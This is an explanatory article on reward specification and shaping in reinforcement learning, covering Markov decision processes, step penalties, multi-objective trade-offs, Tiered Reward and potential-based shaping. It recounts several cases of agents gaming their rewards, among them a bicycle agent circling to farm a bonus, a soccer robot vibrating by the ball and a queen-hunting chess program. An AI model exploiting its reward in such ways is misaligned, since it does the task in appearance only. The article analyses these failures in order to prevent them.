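# Reward specification and reward shaping for tasks with several competing values

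## What does it mean to give an agent a task through rewards?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, called the reward. Over many attempts, it learns to act in ways that make its total reward as large as possible. Reward specification means choosing the rewards so that an agent that collects a lot of reward also does what its designer intended. Reward shaping means adding further rewards to guide the learning. Both are fairly easy to describe when the task has one aim, such as getting out of a maze, but become much harder when the designer cares about several things that conflict, such as speed and the comfort of bystanders.

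The agent learns what its task is only from the reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each thing that can happen. Sorg (2011) points out in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, a doctoral thesis on reward design, that in practice the designer usually builds the source of the reward along with the rest of the machine, although textbook diagrams tend to show the reward arriving from outside. So the reward function is normally software that somebody wrote, and it can have mistakes and gaps like any other software.

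### The Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process. Take a courier robot that carries medicine through a hospital at night. The model has these parts:

- States are the situations the robot can be in: where it stands, how full its battery is, which doors are open.
- Actions are what it can do in a state, such as move forward, turn or wait.
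- Transitions are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and the action. If a door sticks one time in ten, that goes in here.
- The reward is the number the robot receives for a step.
- The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward loses value for each step of delay.

"Markov" means that what happens next can depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that still matters. If the robot's second pass by a ward door is more likely to wake someone than its first, the model is wrong unless the state records whether the robot has already passed that door.

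The same restriction usually applies to the reward. A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action, and possibly on the next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers only rewards of this kind, partly because a reward that can depend on the whole history is hard to learn, since the number of possible histories grows rapidly with their length.

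### Policy, episode and return

A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. Part of a policy might be "at the lift, turn left" or "at the lift, turn left with probability 0.8 and wait with probability 0.2". The agent learns by changing its policy in response to the rewards it receives.

An episode is one run of the task, from a start state until it ends. For the courier that is one delivery. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with later rewards discounted:

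G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the first step, r₂ the reward for the second, and so on. Suppose a very short delivery takes four steps. Nothing of note happens in the first two, so their reward is 0. In the third the robot scrapes a door frame and receives −2. In the fourth it hands over the medicine and receives 10. With γ = 0.9 the return is

G = 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × (−2) + 0.729 × 10 = −1.62 + 7.29 = 5.67.

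With γ = 1 (no discounting), the same episode has a return of 8. With γ = 0.5 the return is only 0.75, because the delivery comes late enough that its reward is cut to an eighth. With γ = 0 only the first step's reward would count, and the robot would have no reason to deliver anything. The discount factor is therefore part of the task. It also matters mathematically in a task that never ends, where a plain sum of rewards can grow without limit, but a γ below 1 keeps the total finite as long as the individual rewards are bounded.

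The same policy can have a different return each night, because doors stick and people step into corridors. One policy therefore usually counts as better than another if it has a higher expected return, which is the average return over all the ways an episode can go, each weighted by its probability. If the delivery above goes as described nine times in ten, and otherwise a blocked corridor leaves the robot with a return of 0, the expected return is 0.9 × 5.67, or about 5.1.

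The agent gives no weight to anything the reward leaves out, however obvious it seemed to the designer. A courier rewarded only for speed will take the quick corridor past the sleeping patients every night, and more training will only make it do so more reliably.

### The reward hypothesis

Much of the field assumes that this one quantity is enough. The reward hypothesis, which Sorg quotes from a 2004 text by Richard Sutton, holds that any goal or purpose can be understood as maximising the expected value of "the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal". A scalar is a single number rather than a list of numbers. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024), the hypothesis was originally meant to organise thinking about goals, though much later work presupposes it. Whether it is true depends on what one requires of a goal, and *Settling the Reward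 Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the conditions under which it holds.

Someone who accepts the hypothesis still has to find the right reward signal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues illustrate this with a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice has to decide what the task is and then construct a reward function that gets Bob to pursue it. They treat reward as an answer only to the second problem, as a language for conveying a task that Alice has already defined in some other way. Alice may know every detail of the environment, but Bob has to learn from interaction alone, with limited means of perceiving and representing what she knows. A gap between the reward Alice wrote and what she wanted is usually called reward misspecification.

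Engineers tend to choose rewards by trial and error. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a water reservoir that also drives a power plant. The designer sets a large penalty for a flood, a positive reward for the power produced at each step, and a negative reward for each step in which farmers get too little water. The designer then trains the agent, looks at what it does, changes the numbers and trains it again, until the behaviour is acceptable.

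### Two roles of reward

In standard practice, a single reward function both defines the task, by evaluating the agent, and guides the agent's behaviour while it learns. Sorg's thesis is largely about separating these two roles. Abel and colleagues adopt the distinction and describe the second role as laying "bread crumbs" that help the agent find a solution.

Sorg's example is a chess program whose designer wants it to win as often as possible. A reward for winning and a penalty for losing express that aim exactly, but the agent receives neither until the game ends, and then has to work out which of its many moves made the difference. An extra reward for capturing the opponent's queen gives the agent feedback much sooner. The designer doesn't value capturing queens in itself and adds this reward only as a hint about how to win.

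A designer may intend a reward for capturing the queen as a hint about how to win at chess, but the learning algorithm adds all the rewards together, which makes the hint part of the task. Suppose a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a captured queen 3. A lost game in which the program captured the queen then has a return of 2, and a won game in which it did not has a return of 1. The best policy under these rewards may well be to go after the queen even if that makes the program lose more games.

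The same confusion also misleads designers who judge the program by its return. They are using the training signal as the measure of success, and the queen-hunter scores very well on it. In many reward design failures, the agent treats a number meant as guidance as the goal, or the designer takes a high score on that number as evidence that the agent has done the task.

Sorg proposes using two reward functions. The designer's reward function describes what the designer cares about and is used only for evaluation. The agent's reward function is whatever signal produces the agent that does best by the designer's standard. Separating the two would have little point for an agent with unlimited ability to learn and plan, but real agents are limited. For example, an agent that can only look a few moves ahead may play better chess with a well-chosen reward for intermediate steps than with a reward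 only for winning.

This proposal assumes, as Sorg acknowledges, that designers know what they want, but in practice they often do not. His other example is a self-driving car. A first attempt at a reward might punish crashes and reward reaching the destination. It is less clear whether it should also punish speeding or changing lanes too often. The designer may not think about the hard shoulder until the car drives on it because the reward doesn't penalize doing so. Keeping the two roles apart would not have helped here, because the designer's statement of the task was incomplete.

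### Three routes through a hospital

The courier can now choose among three routes to the pharmacy, some of which run past wards where people are asleep. Each step takes one minute, and the hospital cares about how long the delivery takes and how many patients it wakes.

| Route | Minutes | Patients woken | Return, as a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | (−4, −3) |
| B | 9 | 1 | (−9, −1) |
| C | 10 | 0 | (−10, 0) |

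The last column comes from a vector reward, which has one component for each value or objective. Each minute, the robot receives two numbers, −1 for the time that passed and minus the number of patients it woke. Adding up each component separately, without discounting, gives the pair in the column. Apart from the vector reward, the model is an ordinary Markov decision process. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also gives each objective its own discount factor, so that delay could count more against one value than against another.

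Any two policies can be ranked or tied by expected return when the reward is a single number, but not always when it is a pair of numbers. For example, route A is better than route C on time but worse on sleep, and the numbers don't show which matters more. Mathematicians call this a partial ordering because it ranks some pairs of options but not others.

The most common way to get a full ranking back is a weighted sum, also known as linear scalarisation: multiply each component by a fixed weight and add. Let a minute have weight 1 and a woken patient weight k, so that k is the number of minutes one patient's sleep is worth. The three totals are

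- A: −4 − 3k
- B: −9 − k
- C: −10

If k = 1, the totals for routes A, B and C are −7, −10 and −10, and the robot should take route A. If k = 3, they are −13, −12 and −10, and it should take route C. Hayes and colleagues use positive weights that add up to 1, which changes the scale of the totals but not their ranking. The weights can also be applied at each step. A robot that receives a single reward combining −1 per minute and −k per woken patient ends up with the same totals, provided both components have the same discount factor. A single reward of this sort is therefore a weighted sum, whether or not the designer thought of it as one, and setting k to zero is also a choice of weight.

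Choosing k is a separate problem, because it is hard to put a price on a patient's sleep. Abel, Dabney and colleagues cite a similar remark by Michael Littman and co-workers that it is hard to put a meaningful dollar figure on scuffing a wall or dropping a clean fork.

Some routes can be compared without deciding how to trade time against waking patients. Imagine a fourth route that takes 12 minutes and wakes one patient. Route C is quicker and wakes nobody, so there is no reason to take the fourth. One option Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of options that nothing dominates, so any option that beats one of them on one objective does worse on another.

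Route A wakes three patients. Route B wakes one but takes five minutes longer than A, and route C wakes none but takes six minutes longer than A. No route both takes less time and wakes fewer patients than another, so all three are on the Pareto front, provided the robot must pick one route and cannot alternate between them at random.

The front is useful because people need to agree on very little to use it. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the one assumption behind it, that getting more of one thing should not make a person worse off if they lose nothing else. Anyone whose preferences satisfy that can find a best option on the front, whether they care mostly about speed or mostly about sleep. With three routes, the front is short enough to show to a ward manager, who can choose one. In larger problems it can contain far too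 many policies to compute, in which case somebody has to say more about what they value before the search can begin.

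## When is a fixed penalty per step enough?

One of the simplest rewards in use is a fixed penalty per step. The agent receives −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, when the episode ends. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this the minimum-time formulation in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*. The designer does not have to specify how the agent should reach the goal or how much partial progress is worth. For the courier robot, the whole specification would be "−1 per minute until the medicine arrives". Whether that is enough depends on how an episode can end and whether the designer cares about anything besides time.

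### Why the return measures time

Suppose an episode takes T steps. Without discounting, its return is

G = (−1) + (−1) + … + (−1) = −T.

The number of steps a policy needs, T, differs from night to night, so a policy's expected return is −E[T]. The policy with the highest expected return is therefore the one that needs the fewest steps on average.

The size of the penalty does not affect this ranking. With −5 per step, every expected return is five times as large, so the same policy is still best. A bonus of 10 on arrival does not change the ranking either if every policy is certain to reach the goal, because each gains the same 10.

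A fixed penalty per step only accounts for the average time, though. A corridor that always takes 10 minutes gets the same expected penalty as one that takes 2 minutes on half of all nights and 18 on the other half. But if a ward needs its medicine within 15 minutes, the second corridor makes the delivery late half the time.

### What has to be true

Mathematicians call this kind of task a stochastic shortest path problem. At each point of a network, an agent chooses where to go next, with some randomness in where it ends up. It tries to reach a destination at the lowest expected cost, where a cost is a negative reward. In *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis trace the problem to Eaton and Zadeh, who wanted to intercept a randomly moving target in the shortest expected time.

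Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis call a policy proper if it reaches the destination with probability 1 from every starting point, and improper otherwise. Their main theorem assumes that at least one proper policy exists and that every improper policy has infinite expected cost from at least one starting point. It also assumes a technical condition that always holds if each state has finitely many actions. Under these assumptions, some optimal policy is proper, and standard algorithms find it.

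A penalty of 1 per step rules out improper policies when a proper one exists. If a policy has any chance of never arriving, the penalties add up without limit in those cases, so its expected total penalty is infinite. But sometimes no proper policy exists. Suppose that on every route, one delivery in a thousand ends with the robot permanently stuck behind a bed, still incurring the penalty at each step. Every policy then has an expected return of minus infinity, so careful and careless policies get the same score.

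A fixed penalty per step can also fail when another reward cancels or outweighs it on some steps. Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, study problems with loops whose total reward is zero or positive, where a policy that never reaches the destination may be optimal. A designer could cause this by accident by giving the courier +1 for each minute at its charging dock, to keep the battery healthy. This cancels the penalty, so staying at the dock all night gives a return of 0, and every delivery that keeps the courier away from the dock gives a negative return.

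The argument also assumes that reaching the goal is the only way to end the episode. Suppose a fall down the stairwell also ends it and carries no extra penalty. A robot that stands 3 steps from the stairs and 8 from the ward gets −3 for falling and −8 for delivering the medicine.

A time limit can create such an exit without anyone noticing. Suppose the limit is 100 steps, and one policy always arrives in 60 steps while another arrives in 10 half the time and otherwise gets lost. If the episode simply stops at the limit, getting lost counts as 100 steps, so the second policy averages 55 and scores better. Vasan and colleagues avoid this by continuing the episode past the limit. When time runs out, they move the robot to a new starting position, keep the same goal, add a penalty for the time the reset takes, and go on counting. In their example, with a limit of 100 and a reset penalty of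 20, a robot that times out three times and then arrives in 25 steps has a return of −385. Counted this way, the policy that gets lost half the time averages 130 steps (if its odds are the same after each reset), so the policy that always arrives in 60 scores better.

Finally, time has to be the only thing that matters. Under a per-step penalty, the courier takes route A and wakes three patients. Chen, Luo and Rosenberg (2022), in *Policy Optimization for Stochastic Shortest Path*, work with costs that vary from step to step and distinguish the fast policy, which minimises the expected number of steps, from the optimal policy, which minimises expected cost. The two coincide when every step has the same cost, which is what a designer assumes by setting a reward of −1 per step.

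### What discounting changes

Many learning algorithms use a discount factor below 1 whether or not the task calls for one. With discounting, the return of an episode of T steps becomes

G = −(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = −(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

Only γᵀ depends on the policy, and a higher γᵀ means a higher return. So the best policy is the one with the highest expected γᵀ.

An obvious alternative for the same task is a reward of +1 on arrival and 0 before. Its discounted return is γᵀ⁻¹, which is γᵀ divided by the constant γ. The two rewards therefore rank all policies in the same order. This includes policies that may never arrive, because γᵀ counts as 0 in episodes that never end.

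This order is no longer the order of average speed. With γ = 0.9:

| Steps to arrive | Average steps | E[γᵀ] | Expected return at −1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 10 | 10 | 0.349 | −6.51 |
| 2 or 22, on a coin flip | 12 | 0.454 | −5.46 |
| 2 or never, on a coin flip | infinite | 0.405 | −5.95 |

A policy that is equally likely to arrive in 2 or 22 steps is slower on average than one that always takes 10, but it scores higher. Arriving in 2 steps instead of 10 raises γᵀ by 0.461, whereas arriving in 22 instead of 10 lowers it by only 0.250, because discounting makes later steps count for less. Even a policy that arrives in 2 steps half the time and never arrives otherwise scores higher than the reliable one. The total penalty for never arriving is only 10 at this discount factor, which is fairly low.

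The effect fades as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.99, the guaranteed 10 steps score 0.904 and the coin flip between 2 and 22 steps scores 0.891. The coin flip scores higher only when γ is below about 0.96. An engineer who picks a discount factor to make learning stable therefore also affects how much risk the agent will take with its arrival time.

### How easily agents learn from it

A reward can describe the right task and still be hard to learn from. When every step brings −1, the agent can't tell from any single reward whether it is getting closer to the goal. The only useful information is that some episodes are shorter than others. A reward of +1 at the goal gives the agent no more information along the way.

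Early theory nevertheless found that an agent can learn much faster with a penalty per step than with a reward only at the goal. Previous work had concluded that an agent that starts with no knowledge often needs exponential time to reach a goal. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, studied tasks without randomness and algorithms such as Q-learning, which estimates the return for every action in every state. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) summarises their results for estimates that all start at zero. Learning time can grow exponentially with the number of states if the only reward is at the goal, but O(|A||S|²) steps are enough with a penalty per step, so the number of steps grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

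To see why, imagine a corridor of 20 cells where one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. Under the goal reward, all estimates stay at zero until the agent first reaches the end, so it chooses at random and has to pick "forward" 20 times in a row. That takes about two million steps on average. Under the step penalty, an action's estimate turns negative once the agent has tried it, while untried actions stay at zero. The agent therefore keeps choosing untried actions and soon reaches the end.

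The penalty helps because starting estimates of zero are optimistic when all true returns are negative. Koenig and Simmons (1996) point out in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* that changing the starting estimates instead of the rewards also makes the problem tractable.

Sowerby and colleagues repeated the comparison on a chain of 60 states with γ = 0.95, where the agent starts at the left end and has to reach the right. The step penalty again led to faster learning. They explain this partly by the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the second best. A larger gap makes it easier to identify the best action while the value estimates are still rough. The gap was about 0.0024 for the goal reward and 0.0485 for the step penalty.

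That is a factor of 20, all of which follows from the formula for the discounted return. The return under the step penalty is the return under the goal reward multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 at γ = 0.95, and shifted by a constant. A goal reward of 20 would give the same action gap as the penalty. The penalty's advantage in action gap is therefore one of scale, and it exists only because Sowerby and colleagues keep all rewards between −1 and 1. Its advantage in exploration doesn't depend on scale.

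A robot arm has infinitely many states, so a bound that contains |S|² means nothing for it. Vasan and colleagues tested the per-step penalty on such tasks, mainly on Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints that has to bring its fingertip to a target. The task has an easy and a hard version, which differ in the size of the target. They trained agents under three formulations, with 30 runs of each:

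- A guiding reward gave the arm a penalty equal to its distance from the target, and +1 while it was inside. Episodes always lasted 1,000 steps.
- A contact reward gave +1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere, again for 1,000 steps.
- The minimum-time version gave −1 per step and ended when the fingertip was in the target and almost at rest.

Learning was fastest with the guiding reward, and slowest and most erratic with the minimum-time version. After training, though, the minimum-time policies reached the target about three times faster on the easy task and about twice as fast on the hard one, and they stayed inside it longer. On the hard task, they also collected more of the guiding reward than policies trained on it.

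The comparison involves more than rewards, because only the minimum-time version required the arm to come almost to rest. Agents trained with the other two formulations often failed to do this, which may partly explain why they also stayed on target for less time. On two real robot arms, the minimum-time policies were only marginally faster than those trained with a guiding reward.

Vasan and colleagues also looked for a way to predict whether learning will succeed. They let the untrained policy, which moves at random, run for 20,000 steps and counted how often it hit the goal. Learning went better on tasks with more accidental hits, and after their simulations they settled on 10 hits as enough. The count depends on the time limit, because a long limit gives the robot more time to find the target but also more time to stay stuck somewhere useless. For one real arm, limits of 3 and 6 seconds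 gave about 13 hits, and a limit of 30 seconds gave about 8. With limits chosen by this rule, four robots learned to reach targets from camera images after between 1.1 and 4.4 hours of experience. Each robot had only five training runs, but a designer can still use the rule before training starts. If random movement practically never reaches the goal, a bare step penalty will probably not work, and the agent needs easier starting tasks or extra guidance.

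### Shorter reasoning in language models

The same problem has come back with language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Each token, a word or piece of a word, is a step, and long reasoning is slow and expensive. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2026) treat this as a shortest path problem in which the goal is a correct final answer.

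A reward of −1 per token and nothing else would fail here, because the model can end the episode at any moment by giving a wrong answer, so the best policy would be to answer immediately. Ayoub and colleagues instead give a wrong answer a reward of 0 and a correct answer a reward of γᴷ, where γ is the discount factor and K is the number of reasoning tokens. They don't discount the tokens of the final answer. When they discounted the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 per cent, partly because the model sometimes dropped zeros from long numbers.

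The closer γ is to 1, the less accuracy the model gives up for brevity. Suppose one way of reasoning is right 90% of the time and uses 400 tokens, and another is right 85% of the time and uses 200. The longer one scores higher if 0.90 × γ⁴⁰⁰ exceeds 0.85 × γ²⁰⁰, which holds for γ above roughly 0.9997. Ayoub and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of policies, if γ is close enough to 1, the best policy has the highest possible accuracy and, among the policies with that accuracy, the shortest successful answers on average. How close γ must be depends on the problem and the model.

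Some of their results, each comparing a model trained without discounting to the same model trained with it:

| Model and test | Accuracy without → with (%) | Mean tokens without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 91.06 → 91.07 | 218 → 170 |
| Llama 3 8B, GSM8K | 80.87 → 81.07 | 125 → 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 64.80 → 64.55 | 491 → 385 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | 24.48 → 24.75 | 328 → 258 |
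| Phi-4, AMC 2023 | 51.00 → 61.00 | 1,134 → 716 |
| Phi-4, OLYMPIAD | 36.91 → 35.67 | 1,060 → 708 |

Responses became 13 to 37 per cent shorter in these cases, and accuracy mostly did not change. This is a little less surprising given that Ayoub and colleagues tried several discount factors and reported the one with the shortest responses among those that preserved training accuracy. The models were also small by 2026 standards and worked on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

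In a separate test on another small model, Qwen3 1.7B, Ayoub and colleagues varied 1 − γ between 0.0000001 and 0.0000005. More discounting reliably shortened the responses but could make them less accurate. The loss of accuracy probably comes from the training process rather than, as they suggest, from a discount factor too far from 1. Even at the strongest setting, 1,000 tokens of reasoning reduce the reward for a correct answer by only 0.05%, so a model that really maximised this reward would almost never trade a correct answer for a shorter one. Ayoub and colleagues also warn that a model that changes too quickly can learn to stop early and forget how to reason, and they add a penalty that keeps each update small.

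Other groups subtract a small penalty for each token instead of discounting. Ayoub and colleagues say their theory also covers this method, so a small enough penalty should also prioritize accuracy first and length second.

### A good exit and a bad exit

The size of the step penalty matters once an episode can end badly. The standard illustration is a small grid from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. *Tiered Reward* (Zhou, Raman and colleagues, 2022) cites the 2010 edition. The grid is four cells by three, with one cell blocked. One exit gives a reward of +1, and the exit next to it gives −1. Each move goes as intended with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1, so an agent that walks past the −1 exit may slip into it.

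Editions of the textbook differ in the exact thresholds. The ranges below come from Gao's (2021) university lecture notes, *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*. Other policies are optimal in the gaps between them.

| Reward per step | What the optimal policy does |
|---|---|
| below −1.6284 | generally heads for the nearest exit, even if it is the bad one |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | takes the shortest way to the good exit and accepts the risk of slipping into the bad one |
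| −0.04 | takes a longer, safer way round, but still runs a small risk |
| −0.0221 to 0 | takes no risk at all, and will bump into a wall again and again to avoid one |
| above 0 | stays away from both exits for ever |

These changes depend on how large the step penalty is relative to the difference between the exits' rewards, which is 2. Shifting 10 percentage points of probability from the bad exit to the good one raises the expected exit reward by 0.2. At a step penalty of 0.04, that gain offsets a detour of five steps. At 0.4, it offsets only half a step, which is shorter than any detour. At 1.7, even replacing a certain bad exit with a certain good one offsets little more than one extra step, so the agent gives up on the good exit from any cell where the bad one is clearly closer.

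A fixed penalty per step weighs time against safety, even if the designer meant it only as a mild encouragement to hurry. In the 4 × 3 grid, the designer can solve for the optimal policy and inspect it, but in a large task nobody knows in advance at which penalty values the optimal policy changes.

### Tiered Reward

Zhou and colleagues propose a rule for choosing reward values without knowing how the environment behaves. They consider tasks with goal, obstacle and background states, in which reaching a goal or an obstacle ends the episode. They only rule out policies that are worse than another in every respect. They don't try to settle trade-offs, such as whether a 5% better chance of reaching the goal justifies an 8% higher chance of hitting an obstacle.

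One policy dominates another if, at every time t, it is at least as likely to have reached a goal by t and at most as likely to have hit an obstacle by t, and it is strictly better on at least one of these at some time. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it. The courier's routes were compared in the same way, but here we compare the probability and timing of reaching a goal or hitting an obstacle.

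Rewards can be in the right order and still produce a bad policy. Zhou and colleagues drew 1,000 random rewards for the 4 × 3 grid, with the obstacle's reward below the background's and the background's below the goal's, and γ = 0.9. In 90.5% of cases the resulting policy was dominated. One of their examples gives −1 for the obstacle, −0.9 for each background step and 0 for the goal. Wandering forever then has a discounted total of −0.9/(1 − 0.9) = −9, which is worse than the −1 for falling into the obstacle.

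Their remedy, which they call Tiered Reward, is the condition

r(obstacle) < r/(1 − γ) < r(goal).

The middle term is the return from staying in the background for ever. Hitting an obstacle has to be worse than that and reaching the goal has to be better. The proof is short. If the agent reaches the goal one step later, at step t + 1 instead of t, its return changes by

γᵗ(1 − γ) × [r/(1 − γ) − r(goal)],

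which is negative under the condition, so any delay in reaching the goal lowers the return. The same expression with the obstacle's reward is positive, so any delay in hitting an obstacle raises it. Now suppose some other policy dominated the one that maximises the reward. It would reach goals earlier and obstacles later, and would therefore have a higher return, which is a contradiction.

The condition allows only a small step penalty. If the obstacle's reward is −1, the penalty for each background step must be less than 1 − γ, which is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. The usual textbook step reward of −0.04 therefore meets the condition at γ = 0.9 but not at γ = 0.99. Because the condition is sufficient but not necessary, failing it doesn't prove that the policy is dominated, only that the guarantee no longer applies.

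Many policies are Pareto-optimal, and the reward values still determine which one the agent learns. In the same grid, rewards of −1, −0.1 and +1 for obstacle, background and goal lead to a policy that heads for the goal at some risk. Rewards of −1, 0 and +0.5 lead to a more cautious policy. Neither policy dominates the other, and Tiered Reward provides no basis for choosing between them.

The scheme extends to more than three tiers, for instance when a task has subgoals such as fetching a key and then opening a door. All rewards are then zero or negative, and the penalty per step in each tier has to be more than 1/(1 − γ) times the penalty in the tier above. In several grid worlds, agents learned faster with such rewards than with a plain step penalty, and extra tiers often helped further. But the penalties grow quickly. With five tiers and γ = 0.99, one set of rewards is 0, −5, −505, −50,505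 and −5,050,505. When Zhou and colleagues rescaled these to lie between −1 and 0, as neural network training often requires, the upper tiers became almost indistinguishable, so the researchers used γ = 0.5 in those experiments.

For the courier, a designer might put "medicine delivered" in the top tier, ordinary minutes in the middle and any minute that wakes a patient at the bottom. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of −1 for an ordinary minute, a minute that wakes someone needs a penalty of more than 10. The total discounted penalty is then about 6.5 for route C and more than 10 each for routes A and B, so the robot takes route C. The ward manager may well agree with that choice, but the threshold of 10 came from the discount factor, not from a judgment about how much a patient's sleep is worth.

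## Can extra rewards speed up learning without changing the task?

Designers often add rewards for progress when a step penalty alone gives an agent too little to learn from. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026), a paper on robot training, lists some that engineers write by hand and others that a program learns from videos of people doing the task. But an added reward can change which policy is best, as the reward for capturing the queen can in chess. Vasan and colleagues' simulated arm learned faster with an added reward but ended up slower.

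### Riding in circles

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes the best-known failure of reward shaping. The agent had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It collected reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the other half.

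Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with four positions in a line and a goal beyond the fourth. Each move along the line gives a reward of −1, and the final move into the goal gives 100. If each forward move along the line earns an extra 3, it gives +2 while a backward move still gives −1, so going forward and back earns +1. Without discounting, the agent can always earn another +1 before it collects the 100, so it never has a reason to enter the goal.

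*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes a similar case in which designers rewarded a soccer robot for touching the ball, and it learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate.

The fix for the bicycle is to also subtract 3 from the reward for each backward move. Going forward and back then gives a total reward of −2, as it did before the bonus was added.

### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential (Φ is the Greek letter phi). When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

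F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the line of four positions, the potentials could be 0, 3, 6 and 9. By the theorem, adding rewards of this form never changes which policies are optimal in any environment, even if the designer chose the potential badly. Any other form of added reward can change the optimal policies in some environments.

To prove the first half, add up the extra rewards. Over three steps they come to

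[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Each state in the middle appears twice, once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. For an episode of T steps this leaves

shaped return = original return + γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state).

If the potential is zero wherever an episode can end, the middle term is zero. The return then changes only by −Φ(first state), and the agent's policy doesn't affect the first state. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the ranking of all policies stays the same, including those that aren't optimal. This matters in practice because training rarely finds the best policy. In a task that never ends, the middle term also vanishes when γ is below 1, because γᵀ shrinks to zero.

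The potential at the end of an episode is easy to get wrong. Suppose the courier robot earns 5 for a delivery and nothing otherwise, without discounting. The potential is 0 at the start, 9 outside the ward door and 0 once the robot has handed over the medicine. A delivery has a return of 5. But if a time limit stops the episode while the robot is outside the door, its return is 9, so waiting there is better than delivering. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2017), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, suggest adding one last transition to every episode, into an extra state with zero potential. That transition subtracts the 9 the courier gained by reaching the door.

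The second half of the theorem is easiest to see without discounting. If the additions are not differences in a potential, some pair of states must be connected by two routes that collect different total bonuses. One can then build an environment in which the route with the smaller bonus is slightly better under the original reward, but the bonuses make the agent prefer the other route. Some other additions can still be harmless, such as a bonus on arrival, but the designer has to know that every policy is certain to arrive. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) gives the full set of safe changes for a given task. An observer therefore cannot tell from an agent's optimal behaviour which of these rewards it was trained on.

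### Shaping as a first guess

The theorem permits any potential, but some are much more helpful than others. According to Klassen, the ideal potential of a state is the expected return of the best policy from that state. The designer doesn't know this return, since finding it is most of the problem, but can often estimate it. Ng and colleagues used grids in which each step gives a reward of −1 and a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. From a cell 8 moves from the goal, the agent needs about 8/0.8 = 10 steps, so the estimate for that cell is −10.

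In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) found that, for some learners, shaping with a potential has the same effect on learning as adding that potential to the initial value estimates. He compares two Q-learning agents. The first receives shaping rewards. The second receives none, but its starting estimate for every action in state s is higher than the first agent's by the potential Φ(s).

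After a step from s to s′ with reward r, each agent compares its old estimate to what it has just learned:

- The first agent compares Q(s, a) to r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′).
- The second agent compares Q(s, a) + Φ(s) to r + γ[max Q(s′) + Φ(s′)].

The gap between the two sides is the same for both agents, so they make the same correction. Given the same experiences, their estimates always differ by exactly Φ(s). This difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect which action looks best. Both agents therefore behave identically under any rule that chooses actions based only on differences between estimates, as almost all common rules do.

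So for these learners, shaping rewards given throughout training do no more than a better starting guess would. A bad guess can also slow learning a lot before experience corrects it. Wiewiora warns that starting estimates set too low can bring back the exponential search times Koenig and Simmons found.

This can happen with a sensible-looking potential. Imagine a corridor in which the goal is 20 moves away and brings +1, all other rewards are 0, γ is 0.95 and the potential is minus the distance to the goal. An agent that stands still at the start receives

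0.95 × (−20) − (−20) = +1

on every step. Moving forward brings 1.95, and the theorem guarantees that going to the goal is still optimal. But an agent that happens to try standing still first sees its estimate for that action rise, and may go on choosing it. Adding 20 to the potential of every state except the goal removes this income at the start. Müller and Kudenko (2025) derive more generally how shifting the potential by a constant can make shaping more effective, depending on the starting estimates and the task's own rewards.

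For small problems, Wiewiora advises setting the starting estimates directly instead of adding shaping rewards. His result that the two methods are equivalent applies to learners that store a separate number for each state and action. With continuous states, shaping may still be useful because the designer can write a potential for any state, while starting estimates are harder to set.

### Shaping a vector reward

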